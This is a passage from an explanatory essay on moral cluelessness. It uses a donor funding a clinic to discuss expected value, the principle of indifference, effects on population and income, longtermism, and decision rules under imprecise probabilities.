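|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 69% | 5 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 52% | 5 |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 50.2% | 5 |
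| 1 trillion | 1 million | 50.0002% | 5 |

The last column does not change because every remote outcome has an equally likely opposite. If the remote effects of funding are equally likely to be 1,000 extra lives or 1,000 lost lives, the total is either 1,005 or −995, and the average is 5.

Lenman thinks a reason worth five lives is extremely weak when so much more is at stake. The MIT handout replies that a human life does not become less valuable because other lives also depend on the decision. The chance of choosing the better option, which measures the donor's success, does become tiny, but the five patients lose as much by dying in a world with a turbulent future as in one with a quiet future.

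He also asks why anyone who cares about actual results should follow expected value at all. If the answer is that following it produces the best actual results, nobody can check that over all of history either. The handout suggests that expected value may instead be part of what makes an action right, since morality concerns how people should act on what they know.

An example of Hájek's supports that suggestion. A psychopath considers connecting a doomsday device to a fair coin, so that heads would kill billions of people, but decides against it. It is not true that billions would have died if he had connected the device, because the coin might have landed tails. Yet connecting it would have been monstrous. The 50% chance of billions of deaths easily explains why, whereas a standard based only on what would have happened cannot.

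### The principle of indifference

Lenman's main objection is to the claim that p and q are equal. The donor has not observed either probability, and she infers that they are equal only because she has no reason to think one is higher. This inference relies on the principle of indifference, on which you should have the same credence in each of several competing possibilities if your evidence supports none of them more than another.

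Without some principle of that kind, there would be nothing wrong with a donor being 90% confident that funding would lead to the dictator while admitting that she had no evidence either way. But the principle leads to contradictions. Suppose you know only that someone will take a book from a shelf and that its cover is a single colour. The book is either red or not red, so by the principle your credence in red should be one-half. It is also either red, blue, green, yellow or some other colour, so your credence in red should be one-fifth. Philosophers call this the problem of multiple partitions, because the answer depends on how you divide up the possibilities.

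With books, one can reply that neither list of colours is natural and that the principle gives no answer. That reply is harder to make about quantities such as time and speed, because both descriptions seem natural. Suppose a donor knows only that an ambulance will take between one and two hours to cover the 60 kilometres from the clinic to a hospital. If she treats all times as equally likely, the chance that it arrives within 80 minutes is one-third. She could equally say that its average speed will be between 30 and 60 kilometres an hour. If she treats all speeds as equally likely, the chance that it exceeds 45 kilometres an hour, and so arrives within 80 minutes, is one-half. The same problem explains why Laplace's rule and the Jeffreys prior gave different death rates for a new drug.

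Many philosophers, including Lenman, have therefore abandoned the principle. Greaves thinks they go too far, because the contradictions refute only the unrestricted version. If you know only that a coin has two sides, any credence in heads other than one-half seems arbitrary. Medical statisticians often begin with a prior that favours no result. Someone who refused ever to reason this way would have no grounds for believing a doctor's estimate of how likely he was to have a disease after a positive test.

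She cannot say exactly which restricted version is correct, but she argues that remote effects are a clear case where it applies, because every story in which helping the old woman across the road leads to a dictator in the twenty-second century has an exact counterpart in which not helping her leads to him. The two stories are equally plausible, so they deserve equal credence.

This is a strong reply, because dividing the possibilities differently does not disturb the symmetry. If the donor splits "funding leads to a dictator" into dictators born in Africa and dictators born elsewhere, she can split "keeping the money leads to a dictator" in the same way. The contradiction arose because splitting "not red" into blue, green and yellow has no matching effect on "red". Greaves uses the term simple cluelessness for ignorance of remote effects where no reason favours either option, and she considers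 it harmless for anyone who goes by expected value.

### Large benefits and repeated choices

Lenman imagines Allied commanders choosing between two beaches for the invasion of France in 1944. One choice is probably much better for the future of civilisation, but they have no idea which. They do know that landing at the first beach will break a dog's leg. On the expected-value reply, they should choose the second beach to spare the dog. Lenman finds it hard to believe that a dog's broken leg could settle such an important choice.

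Cowen traces this intuition to what he calls the principle of roughness. If you judge Mozart and Beethoven to be roughly equal, discovering one more short piano piece by Beethoven need not make him the greater composer, but discovering fifty new symphonies as good as his Fifth would. So Cowen replaces the dog with a hundred civilians who will die if the army lands at the first beach. The commanders know no more than before about which beach is better for the war, yet they should obviously choose the other beach. He concludes that uncertainty about the distant future may weaken the case for small benefits but not the case for large ones.

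Burch-Brown, in *Clues for Consequentialists* (2014), doubts that making an action larger helps, since larger actions probably have larger hidden consequences too. If a programme prevents 500 deaths instead of five and the standard deviation of its remote effects also rises a hundredfold, the chance that it turns out better is still 50.2%. Her doubt is a problem for anyone who wants confidence about the actual outcome, but it does not affect the expected difference, which has risen to 500 deaths prevented.

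Cowen has another argument that does not depend on size. There is some chance that the future will be short, perhaps because an asteroid strikes, in which case the near-term benefit is almost all there is. If we cannot estimate anything beyond that benefit, he says, we should base our choice on the short future. But this again requires the long futures to favour neither side, so it is a version of the expected-value reply rather than an alternative to it.

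Burch-Brown's own answer to Lenman is statistical. The average of many die rolls is predictable even though no single roll is, because the countless small influences on each roll cancel out. She argues that some patterns of action likewise tend to have better consequences, even though we cannot know the effects of a single action. On her view, this gives us reason to adopt strategies based on those patterns. A strategy might be a rule, a character trait or the direct pursuit of expected value.

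If 10,000 donors each fund a post like the clinician's, and the remote effects of each are independent with a standard deviation of 1,000 lives, the posts together avert 50,000 deaths, while their combined remote effects have a standard deviation of 100,000 lives. The chance that funding them all turns out better than funding none rises to 69%. With 160,000 donors it is about 98%.

These results depend heavily on the gifts' remote effects being independent of one another. All the donors act on the same history, so a single war could reverse the effects of thousands of gifts. Burch-Brown acknowledges that the method applies only to events that behave as if they had an underlying probability distribution, and that it is difficult to specify when small influences wash out. The results also depend on the remote effects averaging zero. If each gift's remote effects cause a net loss of five lives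 on average, the chance that the total outcome is better stays at 50%, however many donors take part. If the average loss is greater than five, each extra gift makes a bad total more likely.

### Accepting the ignorance

Several philosophers have answered Lenman without claiming that the donor can know more than Lenman allows. Dorsey (2012), in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness*, compares Lenman's argument with scepticism about the external world. People cannot prove that they are not dreaming, but few conclude that there is no world outside their minds. Dorsey argues that our ignorance of consequences should trouble consequentialists no more than scepticism troubles people who believe in physical objects.

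The comparison shows that a theory can be true even if nobody can tell what it implies in practice. But the comparison is less reassuring to someone who has to act, because most people think it very unlikely that they are dreaming their whole lives, whereas large unforeseen consequences are close to certain.

In a 2026 article in *The Journal of Ethics*, Slater discusses two replies that he thinks others have neglected. Consequentialists could accept that they rarely know which actions are right but deny that this counts against the truth of their view. They could also point to closed scenarios, which are cases described so that an action cannot have massive later effects. For example, if two people are alone on a planet that will be destroyed in an hour, and one can relieve the other's pain, a consequentialist can say what is right.

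A closed scenario disproves the claim that consequentialists can never judge any action, but the transplant case isn't closed, because the five people saved by the donor's organs will go on living among others. The first reply is awkward too, because anyone who judges actions by their actual consequences and accepts that we don't know them all must also accept that we don't know whether Hitler acted wrongly. Judging by expected value avoids this, since murdering millions of people had a terrible expected value on any reasonable evidence. Slater expects few readers to be satisfied with either reply, and thinks their dissatisfaction may show what they demand of a moral theory.

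Another response is to count fewer things as consequences. In ordinary speech we often treat a chain of causes as broken when another person makes a free choice or a coincidence intervenes. Friederich (2025), in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, draws a related distinction. Pressing a switch lights a lamp in almost any circumstances, so he calls the link insensitive. If a donated bed net saves a child who becomes a brutal military leader, the link between the net and the harm the leader does depends on a vast number of coincidences, and singling out the net as the cause is arbitrary. He thinks donors may ignore such effects.

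That fits how we assign blame, but it is a weaker guide to what the donor should want, since the leader's victims suffer whether or not her gift counts as the cause. The MIT handout makes the similar point that our reason to send food during a famine does not depend on whether a corrupt government or a drought caused it. If the donor learned that this clinician would save a future mass murderer, that information would be relevant under any theory of causation.

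Giving up consequentialism may even make the problem worse. Many people believe that causing harm is harder to justify than failing to provide a benefit. MacAskill and Mogensen imagine enchanted dice that pay $1 to whoever rolls them and will either save a life or kill someone, with no reason to expect one result more than the other. Most people who hold this belief would refuse to roll. But funding the clinician or driving to a shop is a similar gamble. Suppose the donation will eventually cause 1,000 deaths and prevent 1,000 others. If each death it causes counts twice as heavily as one it prevents, the total is 1,000 + 5 − 2,000, or −995. The donor would have to keep her money and, as far as possible, do nothing. MacAskill and Mogensen regard this result as absurd, and think such a theory can best avoid it by accepting a demanding duty to improve the distant future.

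### How nearly equal the chances must be

The donor's reasoning depends heavily on p and q being almost exactly equal. Suppose the remote effects of funding will be either 1,000 lives better or 1,000 lives worse than those of keeping the money. If the chance of the better result is 49.75% instead of 50%, the remote effects have an expected value of −5 lives and cancel the clinician's whole benefit. If the difference is a million lives either way, a chance just 0.00025 percentage points below 50% is enough to cancel it.

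Cowen gives an example in which such a small shift decides the choice. The commanders know that the first beach would be better in a windstorm, and know nothing else about which is better for the war. Although a windstorm is very unlikely, they should choose the first beach, even if it means the dog breaks a leg. Cowen considers this good news, because people usually do know a little about the major consequences of what they do. It is only partly good news for the donor, because a little knowledge about the distant future could outweigh the five lives as easily as it outweighs the dog's broken leg.

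Friederich doubts that exact equality holds even in Greaves's example. Someone who helps an old woman across the road is more likely to know her five years later and to have fallen in love with her son. He proposes a looser test, on which cluelessness is simple if we have no reason to think that either action's unforeseeable consequences would tend to be substantially better. This test describes the example more accurately, but we have to judge "substantially" against the foreseeable benefit. A tendency worth five lives may be slight compared with everything that will happen in the next thousand years, but it would still change the donor's decision.

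Cluelessness is called complex, rather than simple, when there are real reasons on both sides. Yim argues in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* that this distinction fails, so the principle of indifference does not rescue even the simple cases. Greaves also thinks complex cases are everywhere, but she keeps the distinction.

The distinction does seem to hold for some questions about the clinician. The donor has no evidence about whether a particular survivor's great-grandchild will be a tyrant or a peacemaker, and each story about funding has its counterpart about keeping the money. But saving five lives tends to change the size of later generations, and there is no equally plausible story in which keeping $30,000 in the bank does the same.

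## Indirect effects with evidence on both sides

If the donor has no matching story to set against an effect, she can't assume that its good and bad versions are equally likely. Greaves gives three conditions for complex cluelessness in a choice between two actions, A and B:

1. There is some reason to think that the unforeseeable consequences of A would tend to be substantially better than those of B.
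2. There is some reason to think the reverse.
3. It is unclear how to weigh these reasons against each other.

"Unforeseeable" is imprecise here, because the donor can foresee that saving lives will affect the size of the population, but not whether the results will be good or bad on balance.

The principle of indifference does not help here, because the arguments about population are not symmetrical. One is that more people will put more pressure on farmland and forests, and another is that they will produce more inventions, which everyone can use. Both may be sound, but they involve different mechanisms, so we cannot infer the size of one effect from the size of the other. Greaves points out that no plausible principle requires a credence of 50% in a claim just because the arguments for and against it are inconclusive. Even a credence of 50% would not ensure that the effects cancel, because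 the harm if a larger population is bad could be ten times the benefit if it is good.

### Births and population

Saving lives does not always make the population larger, because preventing a child's death also prevents some births. Parents who lose a child often have another. Breastfeeding also tends to delay pregnancy, so a mother who stops because her baby has died may conceive again sooner.

Roodman (2014), in *The impact of life-saving interventions on fertility*, reviews the evidence on how many births are averted when a child's life is saved. He concludes that where couples plan for about two children, saving a child averts nearly one birth, and the population hardly changes. Where few couples limit their families, as in Niger and Mali, it averts perhaps a half or a third of a birth. He thinks saving a child rarely averts more than one birth.

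National trends make the effect of child deaths on birth rates look larger than it is. In developing countries between the early 1950s and the late 2000s, child deaths per woman fell by 1.6 and births per woman fell by 3.4, or about two births for each death. But contraception, schooling for girls and economic growth also lowered birth rates, and when women have fewer children, fewer children can die.

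Studies of individual families give lower figures. In the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh, data on about 30,000 births imply that mothers had 0.37 to 0.52 extra births for each baby who died in its first month. An unfinished study of 43,000 women in northern Ghana found that losing a child made no difference to whether a mother had another. The older family studies that Roodman quotes mostly found between 0.2 and 0.7 extra births per death. His figure of nearly one relies on a study of 20 mostly wealthy countries and on the reasonable idea that couples who want two children will replace one who dies.

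Malaria complicates the estimate because it also causes miscarriages and stillbirths. After Sri Lanka nearly eliminated the disease in the late 1940s, births rose in the districts that had suffered most from it. The economist Adrienne Lucas found the clearest increase among first pregnancies, which malaria endangers most.

Bed nets seem to have had a similar effect at first. In *The Effect of Antimalarial Campaigns on Child Mortality and Fertility*, Wilde, Apouey and colleagues (2020) combined the birth histories of more than 800,000 women in 35 African countries with data on malaria and net use. They estimate that nets lowered a child's chance of dying before age five by 11.5%. They also estimate that nets raised the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have over her lifetime at current birth rates, by 0.71. Women wanted fewer children and used more contraception, but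 they were also healthier and more likely to be sexually active. The rise lasted one to three years, and then fertility fell, so many of these births may have happened earlier than they otherwise would have.

Whether the rise in births is temporary matters a great deal. Suppose women have five children each and one child in ten would have died before age five without nets. An 11.5% reduction in these deaths then saves about 0.06 of a child per woman. If the extra 0.71 births per woman were permanent, they would add about twelve times as many people as the nets saved. Nobody can measure the lasting effect until the women have finished having children.

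The donor can work out what different answers would imply. Suppose all five of the clinician's survivors are young children. Let b be the number of births averted per death averted, and n the number of children per woman who grow up in later generations. An extra person adds n ÷ 2 children on average, since each child has two parents. In generation g, counting the survivors' own as the first, the donation adds

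extra people = 5 × (1 − b) × (n ÷ 2)^(g − 1)

The table adds up ten generations.

| Births averted per death averted | 1.5 children per woman | 2 children | 2.5 children |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 | 50 | 166 |
| 0.5 | 9 | 25 | 83 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.2 | −4 | −10 | −33 |

If each death averted also averts half a birth, and women have two children each, the donation adds 25 people, made up of the five survivors and a net 20 others. If each of those 20 adds half as much value as averting a death, together they are worth twice the direct benefit. If each makes the world worse by more than a quarter of the value of averting a death, for instance by leaving less for everyone else, the donation does more harm than good.

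A donation that leaves population size unchanged isn't necessarily neutral. If one birth is averted for each death prevented, a donation that saves five children also means that five others are never born. Someone who thinks that creating a life is as good as saving one would conclude that the donation achieved little beyond sparing the parents grief.

In a talk to students, Greaves (2020) argues that the population effects of saving a child probably outweigh the direct benefit in expected value, as well as in actual outcomes. Saving a child adds perhaps 60 years of life, while the effect on population may continue for thousands of generations. She doesn't know whether it will raise or lower the population, or how a larger population would affect economic growth, the chance of war or the risk of human extinction.

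Friederich thinks the pessimistic side of this argument is weaker than it looks. Writers such as Paul Ehrlich predicted in the 1960s that population growth would lead to catastrophe. Since then life expectancy has risen, extreme poverty has fallen, and better farming has prevented famine on the scale they expected. This is good evidence against the view that saving lives in poor countries soon defeats its own purpose, but much weaker evidence about the effects of a larger population over several centuries. Those effects could make up most of the total effect of saving a life.

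### Schooling and income

Malaria keeps children out of school and may slow their mental development, so controlling it could raise what they earn as adults. *Malaria Eradication in the Americas* (Bleakley 2010) examined campaigns against the disease in the United States around 1920 and in Brazil, Colombia and Mexico around 1955. Between the generation born before a campaign and the one born after it, adult incomes rose more in malarial areas than in areas that had little malaria.

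The timing supports the view that malaria control raised earnings. In Brazil, people born in malarial areas before 1940 grew up before spraying began in the mid-1950s, and they earned less than people from other areas. Among people born after 1960, the gap had disappeared. If poor regions had simply been catching up, the gap would probably not have started closing with people born around 1940 and stopped with those born around 1960.

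Roodman later reran Bleakley's analysis with more census data. In GiveWell's *Revisiting the evidence on malaria eradication in the Americas*, he mostly supports the findings, with more confidence about Latin America than the American South. His technical paper, *Comment*, reports coding errors in the original that seem to have made little difference.

Results elsewhere vary. *Early-life malaria exposure and adult outcomes* (2010) found only modest gains in household consumption among men of prime working age after India's anti-malaria campaign in the 1950s. Wilde and colleagues cite a malaria programme in Uganda that added half a year of schooling. They also cite research by Lucas that found more schooling and better literacy among women in Sri Lanka and Paraguay.

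The campaigns in the Americas prevented most malaria throughout childhood, whereas the clinician treats one illness at a time. The gain per patient should therefore be much smaller, but there are many patients. Suppose, generously, that treatment raises the incomes of 1,000 children by 1% over 40 working years. The total gain is 400 years of average income. If each averted death adds 50 years of life, the direct benefit is 250 years of life. The two benefits would be equal if the donor valued a year of average income as much as seven and a half months of life.

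Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson reached a less encouraging conclusion about whole economies in *Disease and Development* (2007). They studied the worldwide health improvements that began in the 1940s and found that longer life expectancy increased population substantially but total output much less. They found no evidence that it raised income per person.

Both findings could be correct. Bleakley compared people in the same country who had been exposed to more or less malaria as children. If a growing population left less land for every farmer in the country, both groups would be worse off, and comparing them would not show the loss.

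Such a loss can be large in total even if it is too small for anyone to notice. Suppose the five survivors increase the population of a district of 50,000 by 0.01%, and income per person falls by a third of that percentage. Over 40 years, the district would lose about 67 years of average income. That is much less than the 400 years gained if treatment raises the children's incomes by 1%, but more than the 40 years gained if it raises them by 0.1%.

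### Government health care

Emily Clough argued in a 2015 essay in the *Boston Review* that when an outside charity pays for basic health services, the government may provide less and citizens may stop demanding that it provide more. This could happen even if the charity never hired a government health worker, and the harm could continue after the charity left.

Even a small chance that the charity delays government care would matter. Suppose the government would otherwise open its own clinic and avert ten deaths a year. If there is a 5% chance that the charity's presence delays that clinic by ten years, the expected loss is 0.05 × 10 × 10 = 5 deaths, which cancels the clinician's whole benefit.

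There is little direct evidence on how likely such a delay is. The campaign that encouraged Ugandans to press their health centres for better care did not improve health. If public pressure usually achieves so little, losing some of it may cause few additional deaths. But complaining to a local clinic is different from voting out a government that neglects health care, which the campaign did not test. The charity could also increase public pressure, because people who have used a good clinic may be less willing to accept a bad one when the charity leaves.

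Friederich responds to such worries by pointing out that if a charity's side effects are systematic, researchers can study them one at a time. He cites GiveWell, which examined whether the Against Malaria Foundation's distribution of free nets would make mosquitoes resistant to insecticide, damage local markets for nets, treat some people unfairly or draw skilled workers away from more urgent jobs. GiveWell concluded that none of these effects was likely to outweigh the benefit. That is reassuring about those four effects, but they don't include the one Clough raises, which is also harder to study because researchers would have to know what a government would have done over many years without the charity.

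### Farmed animals

Most people eat meat, so saving a human life usually leads farmers to raise and kill more animals. As an invented example, suppose each of the five survivors eats two chickens a year for 50 years, or 500 chickens in all. If each chicken lives for six weeks on a crowded farm, they live about 58 years in total. This harm would outweigh the 250 years of human life only if a year of such a chicken's life were more than four times as bad as a year of human life is good.

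If the survivors become richer and eat 25 chickens a year, the total rises to about 720 chicken-years. The harm then exceeds the benefit if a year of a chicken's life is more than about a third as bad as a year of human life is good. Some people would find that ratio plausible and others absurd, and no measurement could easily settle the disagreement.

The effect also depends on the earlier estimates. If each death prevented leads to one fewer birth, the number of people eating meat hardly changes. If the survivors' chickens roam a village yard and have decent lives, raising more of them might be good. More people may also clear more wild land, which would reduce the number of wild animals, and people disagree about whether those animals' lives are good or bad overall.

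### Counting only the direct effect

Many donors respond to all this by counting the five averted deaths and treating all other effects as zero, because they know the direct effect is good but have no idea what the others add up to.

The same reasoning can support the opposite conclusion. Suppose the donor is confident that the extra chickens will suffer, and considers that harm as bad as one human death. She could say that she knows this effect is bad, has no idea how everything else adds up, and will treat everything else, including the five averted deaths, as zero. She would then keep her money. This is obviously a poor argument, but in both versions the donor chooses one group of effects to count and assumes without evidence that all the others add up to zero.

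In cases of simple cluelessness, symmetry between the options justifies counting their indirect effects as zero. That symmetry is missing when there is evidence on both sides, and being unable to estimate an effect is different from estimating it at zero.

She could instead count every effect that anyone has estimated. If five deaths are averted and the chickens' suffering is as bad as one death, the net total is four. This is better than picking a single effect, but the answer depends on what researchers happen to have studied. Greaves notes that GiveWell's 2012 analysis of the Against Malaria Foundation counted little except deaths averted among children under five. By 2020 GiveWell had added non-fatal illness, stillbirths, savings on treatment, lost immunity and insecticide resistance. Greaves welcomes these improvements but thinks they have only slightly extended what is known. The analysis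 still leaves out effects on the population of later generations. Bracketing is a more careful way of setting some effects aside, but anyone who uses it has to justify setting aside those effects and not others.

A donor could also leave out later generations on principle, rather than for convenience, because she cares only about people alive today. 80,000 Hours rejects this view because it implies indifference to the suffering of everyone outside the chosen group. Greaves gives the example of a button that would set off a nuclear explosion in 2,000 years and kill millions. Almost anyone would think it wrong to press it, however remote the victims are.

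### Making a best guess

The orthodox Bayesian reply is that the donor should treat these effects like any other uncertainty. She should estimate, however roughly, how likely each one is and choose the option with the higher expected value. Greaves concedes that this reply may be correct.

Suppose, as before, that the donation adds a net 20 people besides the survivors. The donor thinks each of them will either add or subtract half the value of an averted death, depending on whether a larger population is good or bad. If p is her credence that it is good, the expected value of funding the clinician is

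5 + 20 × 0.5 × (2p − 1) = 20p − 5

Funding is better than keeping the money if p is above 25%, so a donor who is merely unsure can give. But suppose each extra person matters ten times as much, for better or worse, because of their effects on everyone who comes later. The expected value is then 200p − 95, and p has to be above 47.5%. A donor with a credence of 48% should give and one with a credence of 47% should not, yet neither could explain why her figure is better than the other's.

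This arbitrariness troubles Greaves. If she decided that a larger population was good and gave a fifth of her salary to increase it, she would know that she could just as easily have guessed the opposite. Another donor might make that opposite guess and spend the same amount to reduce the population. The two gifts would cancel out, and both donors would have done better to agree on something else to fund.

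One commenter on the talk proposes that donors avoid guessing about population by also giving to a family planning charity. Some evidence suggests that such programmes work. Between the late 1970s and the late 1990s, births per woman fell from 7.6 to 5.0 in Kenya, which had one of Africa's first population policies, but only from 7.1 to 6.7 in neighbouring Uganda. A donor who offset exactly the number of people she added by saving children would not need to know whether a larger population is good. But she does not know that number. If saving a child averts one birth, the number is zero, and a gift to family planning would itself change the size of the population, which she wanted to avoid. Family planning also has other effects, and it does not address the political worry.

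Greaves also observes that complex cluelessness is common in ordinary life. A government deciding whether to go to war and a person choosing a career both face serious arguments on each side, with no agreed way to weigh them. Most people in these situations use their judgement and don't feel paralysed. This suggests either that donors worry too much or that the three conditions don't fully explain why the donor's choice is troubling. One difference is that people who choose a career usually find out within a few years whether they like it.

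### Guesses that more evidence would change

Gregory Lewis defends making a best guess in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, but thinks donors tend to stop there too soon. His argument depends on how easily a credence would change. Suppose one coin has landed heads in 500 of 1,000 tosses, and a second coin, which may be bent, has never been tossed. A reasonable credence in heads is 50% for both. If each coin is then tossed once and lands heads, Laplace's rule moves the credence to 50.05% for the first coin and 67% for the second. Lewis calls the first credence resilient and the second fragile.

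He regards simple cluelessness as resilient. No amount of research will reveal whether this donation leads to a tyrant or prevents one, so the donor would gain nothing by investigating. In complex cases her credences are fragile, and more evidence or thought could improve them. It would be a mistake for her to think about population for five minutes, decide that the good and bad effects balance, and donate as before. Zero might be a fair estimate of the net effect given what she knows, but with so much at stake she should try to find out more.

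An invented example shows how valuable it could be to find out whether the indirect effects are good or bad. Suppose the donor thinks there is a 60% chance that they are as good as averting 10 deaths and a 40% chance that they are as bad as causing 20. With the 5 deaths averted directly, the total is either +15 or −15.

| What the donor can learn before deciding | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Nothing, so she funds the clinician | (0.6 × 15) − (0.4 × 15) = 3 |
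| A study that is right 80% of the time | (0.48 × 15) − (0.08 × 15) = 6 |
| The truth | 0.6 × 15 = 9 |

In the second and third rows, she keeps her money if the news is bad. Even the imperfect study doubles the expected value of her decision, and a thousand other donors could use the same result. But a study showing whether the clinician directly averts four deaths or six would not change whether she gives. Lewis therefore thinks donors have spent too much effort on precise estimates of direct effects and too little on harder questions that matter more.

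He also argues that rough guesses about such questions are better than nothing. In December 2017, after almost no research, he forecast a 10% chance that another European Union country would schedule a referendum on leaving the union or the euro before 2019. No country did, and he scored 0.02 on a scale where lower is better and always answering 50% gives 0.5. Across all his forecasts he averages about 0.23, compared with about 0.32 for the typical forecaster on the same questions. Many of these questions involved long chains of uncertain inference, so Lewis thinks they differ only in degree from questions about the distant future.

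The difference in degree is very large. The referendum question had an answer within about a year, and Lewis could start from how rarely countries hold such votes. Nobody has checked a forecast of how an extra million people would affect the world 500 years later, so nobody knows whether such forecasts beat chance. Lewis acknowledges that forecasts on these questions have no track record.

His advice is most useful where research is feasible, such as on how many births follow a child's death. Research may not settle other questions, even though the arguments on each side are different in kind. If a century of study would not show whether a larger population makes human extinction more likely, the donor's credence is resilient in practice but may still be arbitrary, and she has to give the charity an answer this year.

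### Choosing actions aimed at the distant future

If most of the value of an action lies in its distant effects, the donor could look for actions whose distant effects are easier to judge. Greaves calls this going longtermist, and tentatively favours it over the other responses she considers. The donor would try to reduce the risk of human extinction or improve political institutions that are likely to last, instead of funding a clinician, whose effects on later centuries are harder to judge.

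Preventing extinction is attractive because it seems much more clearly good than making the population slightly larger, and because so many lives are at stake. Friederich reports that Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill treat 10²⁴ future people as a conservative estimate. If the donor's $30,000 had only a one-in-10¹⁸ chance of preventing extinction, the expected gain would be a million lives.

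Friederich replies that a goal may be clearly good even when it is unclear whether an action will serve it. His example is research on cooling the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. The research might one day help people avoid the worst of climate change, but it might also lead governments to cut emissions less and leave the planet warmer than it would have been. The particles would also change rainfall. Reducing the number of nuclear weapons could make a war less destructive, but it could also make a first strike more tempting, because the other side would have fewer weapons left to retaliate with. Research on dangerous pathogens could help prevent a pandemic, or start one through a laboratory accident.

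These cases meet all three of Greaves's conditions, and the large numbers make mistakes about direction more serious. If the gift has a one-in-10¹⁸ chance of preventing extinction and an equal chance of causing it, its expected effect on extinction is zero. If the two chances differ by 1%, the expected effect is 10,000 lives, but the donor can't tell whether those lives are gained or lost without knowing which chance is larger.

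Friederich accepts that people alive today may have unusual opportunities to influence the distant future, because the risks to human survival may be higher now than ever before. If so, some actions aimed at the distant future could be well worth funding. He objects, though, to choosing them as a way to escape complex cluelessness. Researchers can look for side effects in a malaria charity's past work, but a technology that no one has used has no record to examine. Trying to learn more might itself do some of the harm, since even a small trial of atmospheric cooling could weaken the effort to cut emissions.

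## Choosing with a range of probabilities

A donor may be unable to say why her credence that a larger population is good should be 48% rather than 47%. She could decline to pick a number and say only that it lies between 30% and 70%. An imprecise probability represents such a belief with a set of probability functions instead of a single one. Each function assigns a probability to everything that might happen, and the donor does not single out any of them as correct.

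Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 urn example shows how a set of probabilities can help explain choices that a single probability cannot. The urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. The probability of drawing red is one-third, but the probability of drawing black could be anything from zero to two-thirds. Many people would rather bet on red than on black to win $100, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow" for the same prize. No single probability for black can explain both preferences, because the first requires black to be less likely than red and the second requires it to be more likely. People who bet this way seem to prefer odds they know, which is not obviously a mistake.

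The two main arguments for using a set of probability functions are that choosing a single one would be arbitrary and that the evidence allows many. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) makes both arguments, and suggests that a probability function belongs in the set if it is compatible with the person's evidence. The evidence on how saving lives affects later generations is compatible with a great many of them.

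The second argument needs care because evidence can leave many chances open and still support one credence. Suppose a bag of coins is mixed so that each coin with probability x of landing heads is matched by another with probability 1 − x. If you draw a coin at random, its chance of landing heads could be almost anything, but your credence in heads should be exactly 50%. James Joyce, who defends imprecise probabilities, gave an example of this kind. The donor has no such symmetry to rely on when she thinks about population.

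A critic can also object that 30% and 70% are as arbitrary as 48%. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, mentions one fix, which is to let probability functions belong to the set by degrees, so that the set has no sharp boundary. That describes the donor's state of mind better, but she may still have to decide whether to count a function that only partly belongs.

### The maximality rule

With a set of probability functions, an option has a separate expected value for each function. The maximality rule permits an option unless another option has a higher expected value on every function in the set.

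On the earlier invented figures, funding the clinician averts five deaths and adds a net 20 other people. Each added person counts half as much as an averted death, either for or against funding. If p is the probability that a larger population is good, the expected value of funding is 20p − 5, which rises from 1 to 9 as p rises from 30% to 70%. Funding beats keeping the money at every probability in that range, so the imprecision makes no difference. If each added person matters ten times as much, the expected value is 200p − 95, which runs from −35 to 45 over the same range, and the rule permits either choice.

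One option can be better than another even when their ranges of expected value overlap. Suppose a second clinic has exactly the same indirect effects as the first but averts six deaths instead of five. Its expected value ranges from −34 to 46, which overlaps almost entirely with the first clinic's range of −35 to 45. But the second clinic's expected value is higher by one averted death under every probability function, so the donor must prefer it.

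Mogensen applies the rule to a choice that seems much easier than the donor's. The Make-A-Wish Foundation grants wishes to critically ill children, mostly in rich countries, at an average cost of about $7,500 each. GiveWell estimated in 2018 that the Against Malaria Foundation, the bed-net charity, saved a young child's life for about $4,500. So $30,000 would pay for four wishes or save six or seven children. The philosopher Peter Singer uses a similar comparison to argue that donors should prefer the malaria charity, because saving a life is better than granting a wish.

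Mogensen points out that this holds only if all else is equal, and argues that a donor who wants to do the most good may give to either charity:

1. On any reasonable probability function, almost all of the difference in expected value between the two gifts comes from their long-run effects.
2. The evidence about those effects is so incomplete and mixed that a reasonable set includes some functions on which the wish charity does better.
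3. By the maximality rule, the donor may therefore give to the wish charity.

To show how little it would take, he cites Nick Bostrom's estimate that cutting the risk of human extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. On that estimate, changing the risk by about one in two quadrillion matters as much as the five lives the clinician saves. To reject the second step, a donor would have to be sure that saving children rather than granting wishes does not raise the risk by even that much.

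The argument gives the donor no more reason to choose the wish charity than before. Mogensen also admits that he cannot prove the second step. No one has a settled account of how wide a set of probabilities the evidence requires, so he relies on an intuition that he thinks most people share. The intuition is reasonable, given how small a difference would be enough.

### The two charities in numbers

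Kollin and colleagues turn Mogensen's case into a small calculation. The table gives the value for each of the three parties who can benefit, in this order: a child the nets would save, a child who would get a wish, and future generations.

| | Resources run out | Resources last |
|---|---|---|
| Malaria charity | 10, 0, −100 | 10, 0, 50 |
| Wish charity | 0, 1, −100 | 0, 1, 50 |

If the donor gives to the wish charity, the probability that resources run out is 0.3. If she gives to the malaria charity, it is somewhere between 0.3 and 0.8, because the children it saves may add to the population. Let p be that second probability. Then

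EV(malaria charity) = 10 − 100p + 50(1 − p) = 60 − 150p

EV(wish charity) = 1 − (100 × 0.3) + (50 × 0.7) = 6

The expected value of the malaria charity is 15 if p is 0.3 and −60 if p is 0.8. It equals 6, the same as the wish charity's, when p is 0.36. A donor with a single credence below 0.36 should give to the malaria charity, and one with a credence above 0.36 should give to the wish charity. The donor in this example has a range that includes credences on both sides of 0.36, so the maximality rule permits either gift.

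Worst-case choice gives a definite answer. It finds each option's lowest expected value on any probability function in the set and picks the option whose lowest value is highest. The lowest value is −60 for the malaria charity and 6 for the wish charity, so the donor should grant the wish. By the same rule, she should keep her money when the expected value of funding the clinician runs from −35 to 45.

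Mogensen thinks rationality might allow such pessimism but surely does not require it. A donor who follows the rule would choose doing nothing over a gift with an expected value of anywhere from −1 to a million lives. She can also prefer one option whatever the answer to some question is, yet reject that option while she waits for the answer. In some cases, following the rule even means paying to avoid free information.

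### Setting the unclear effects aside

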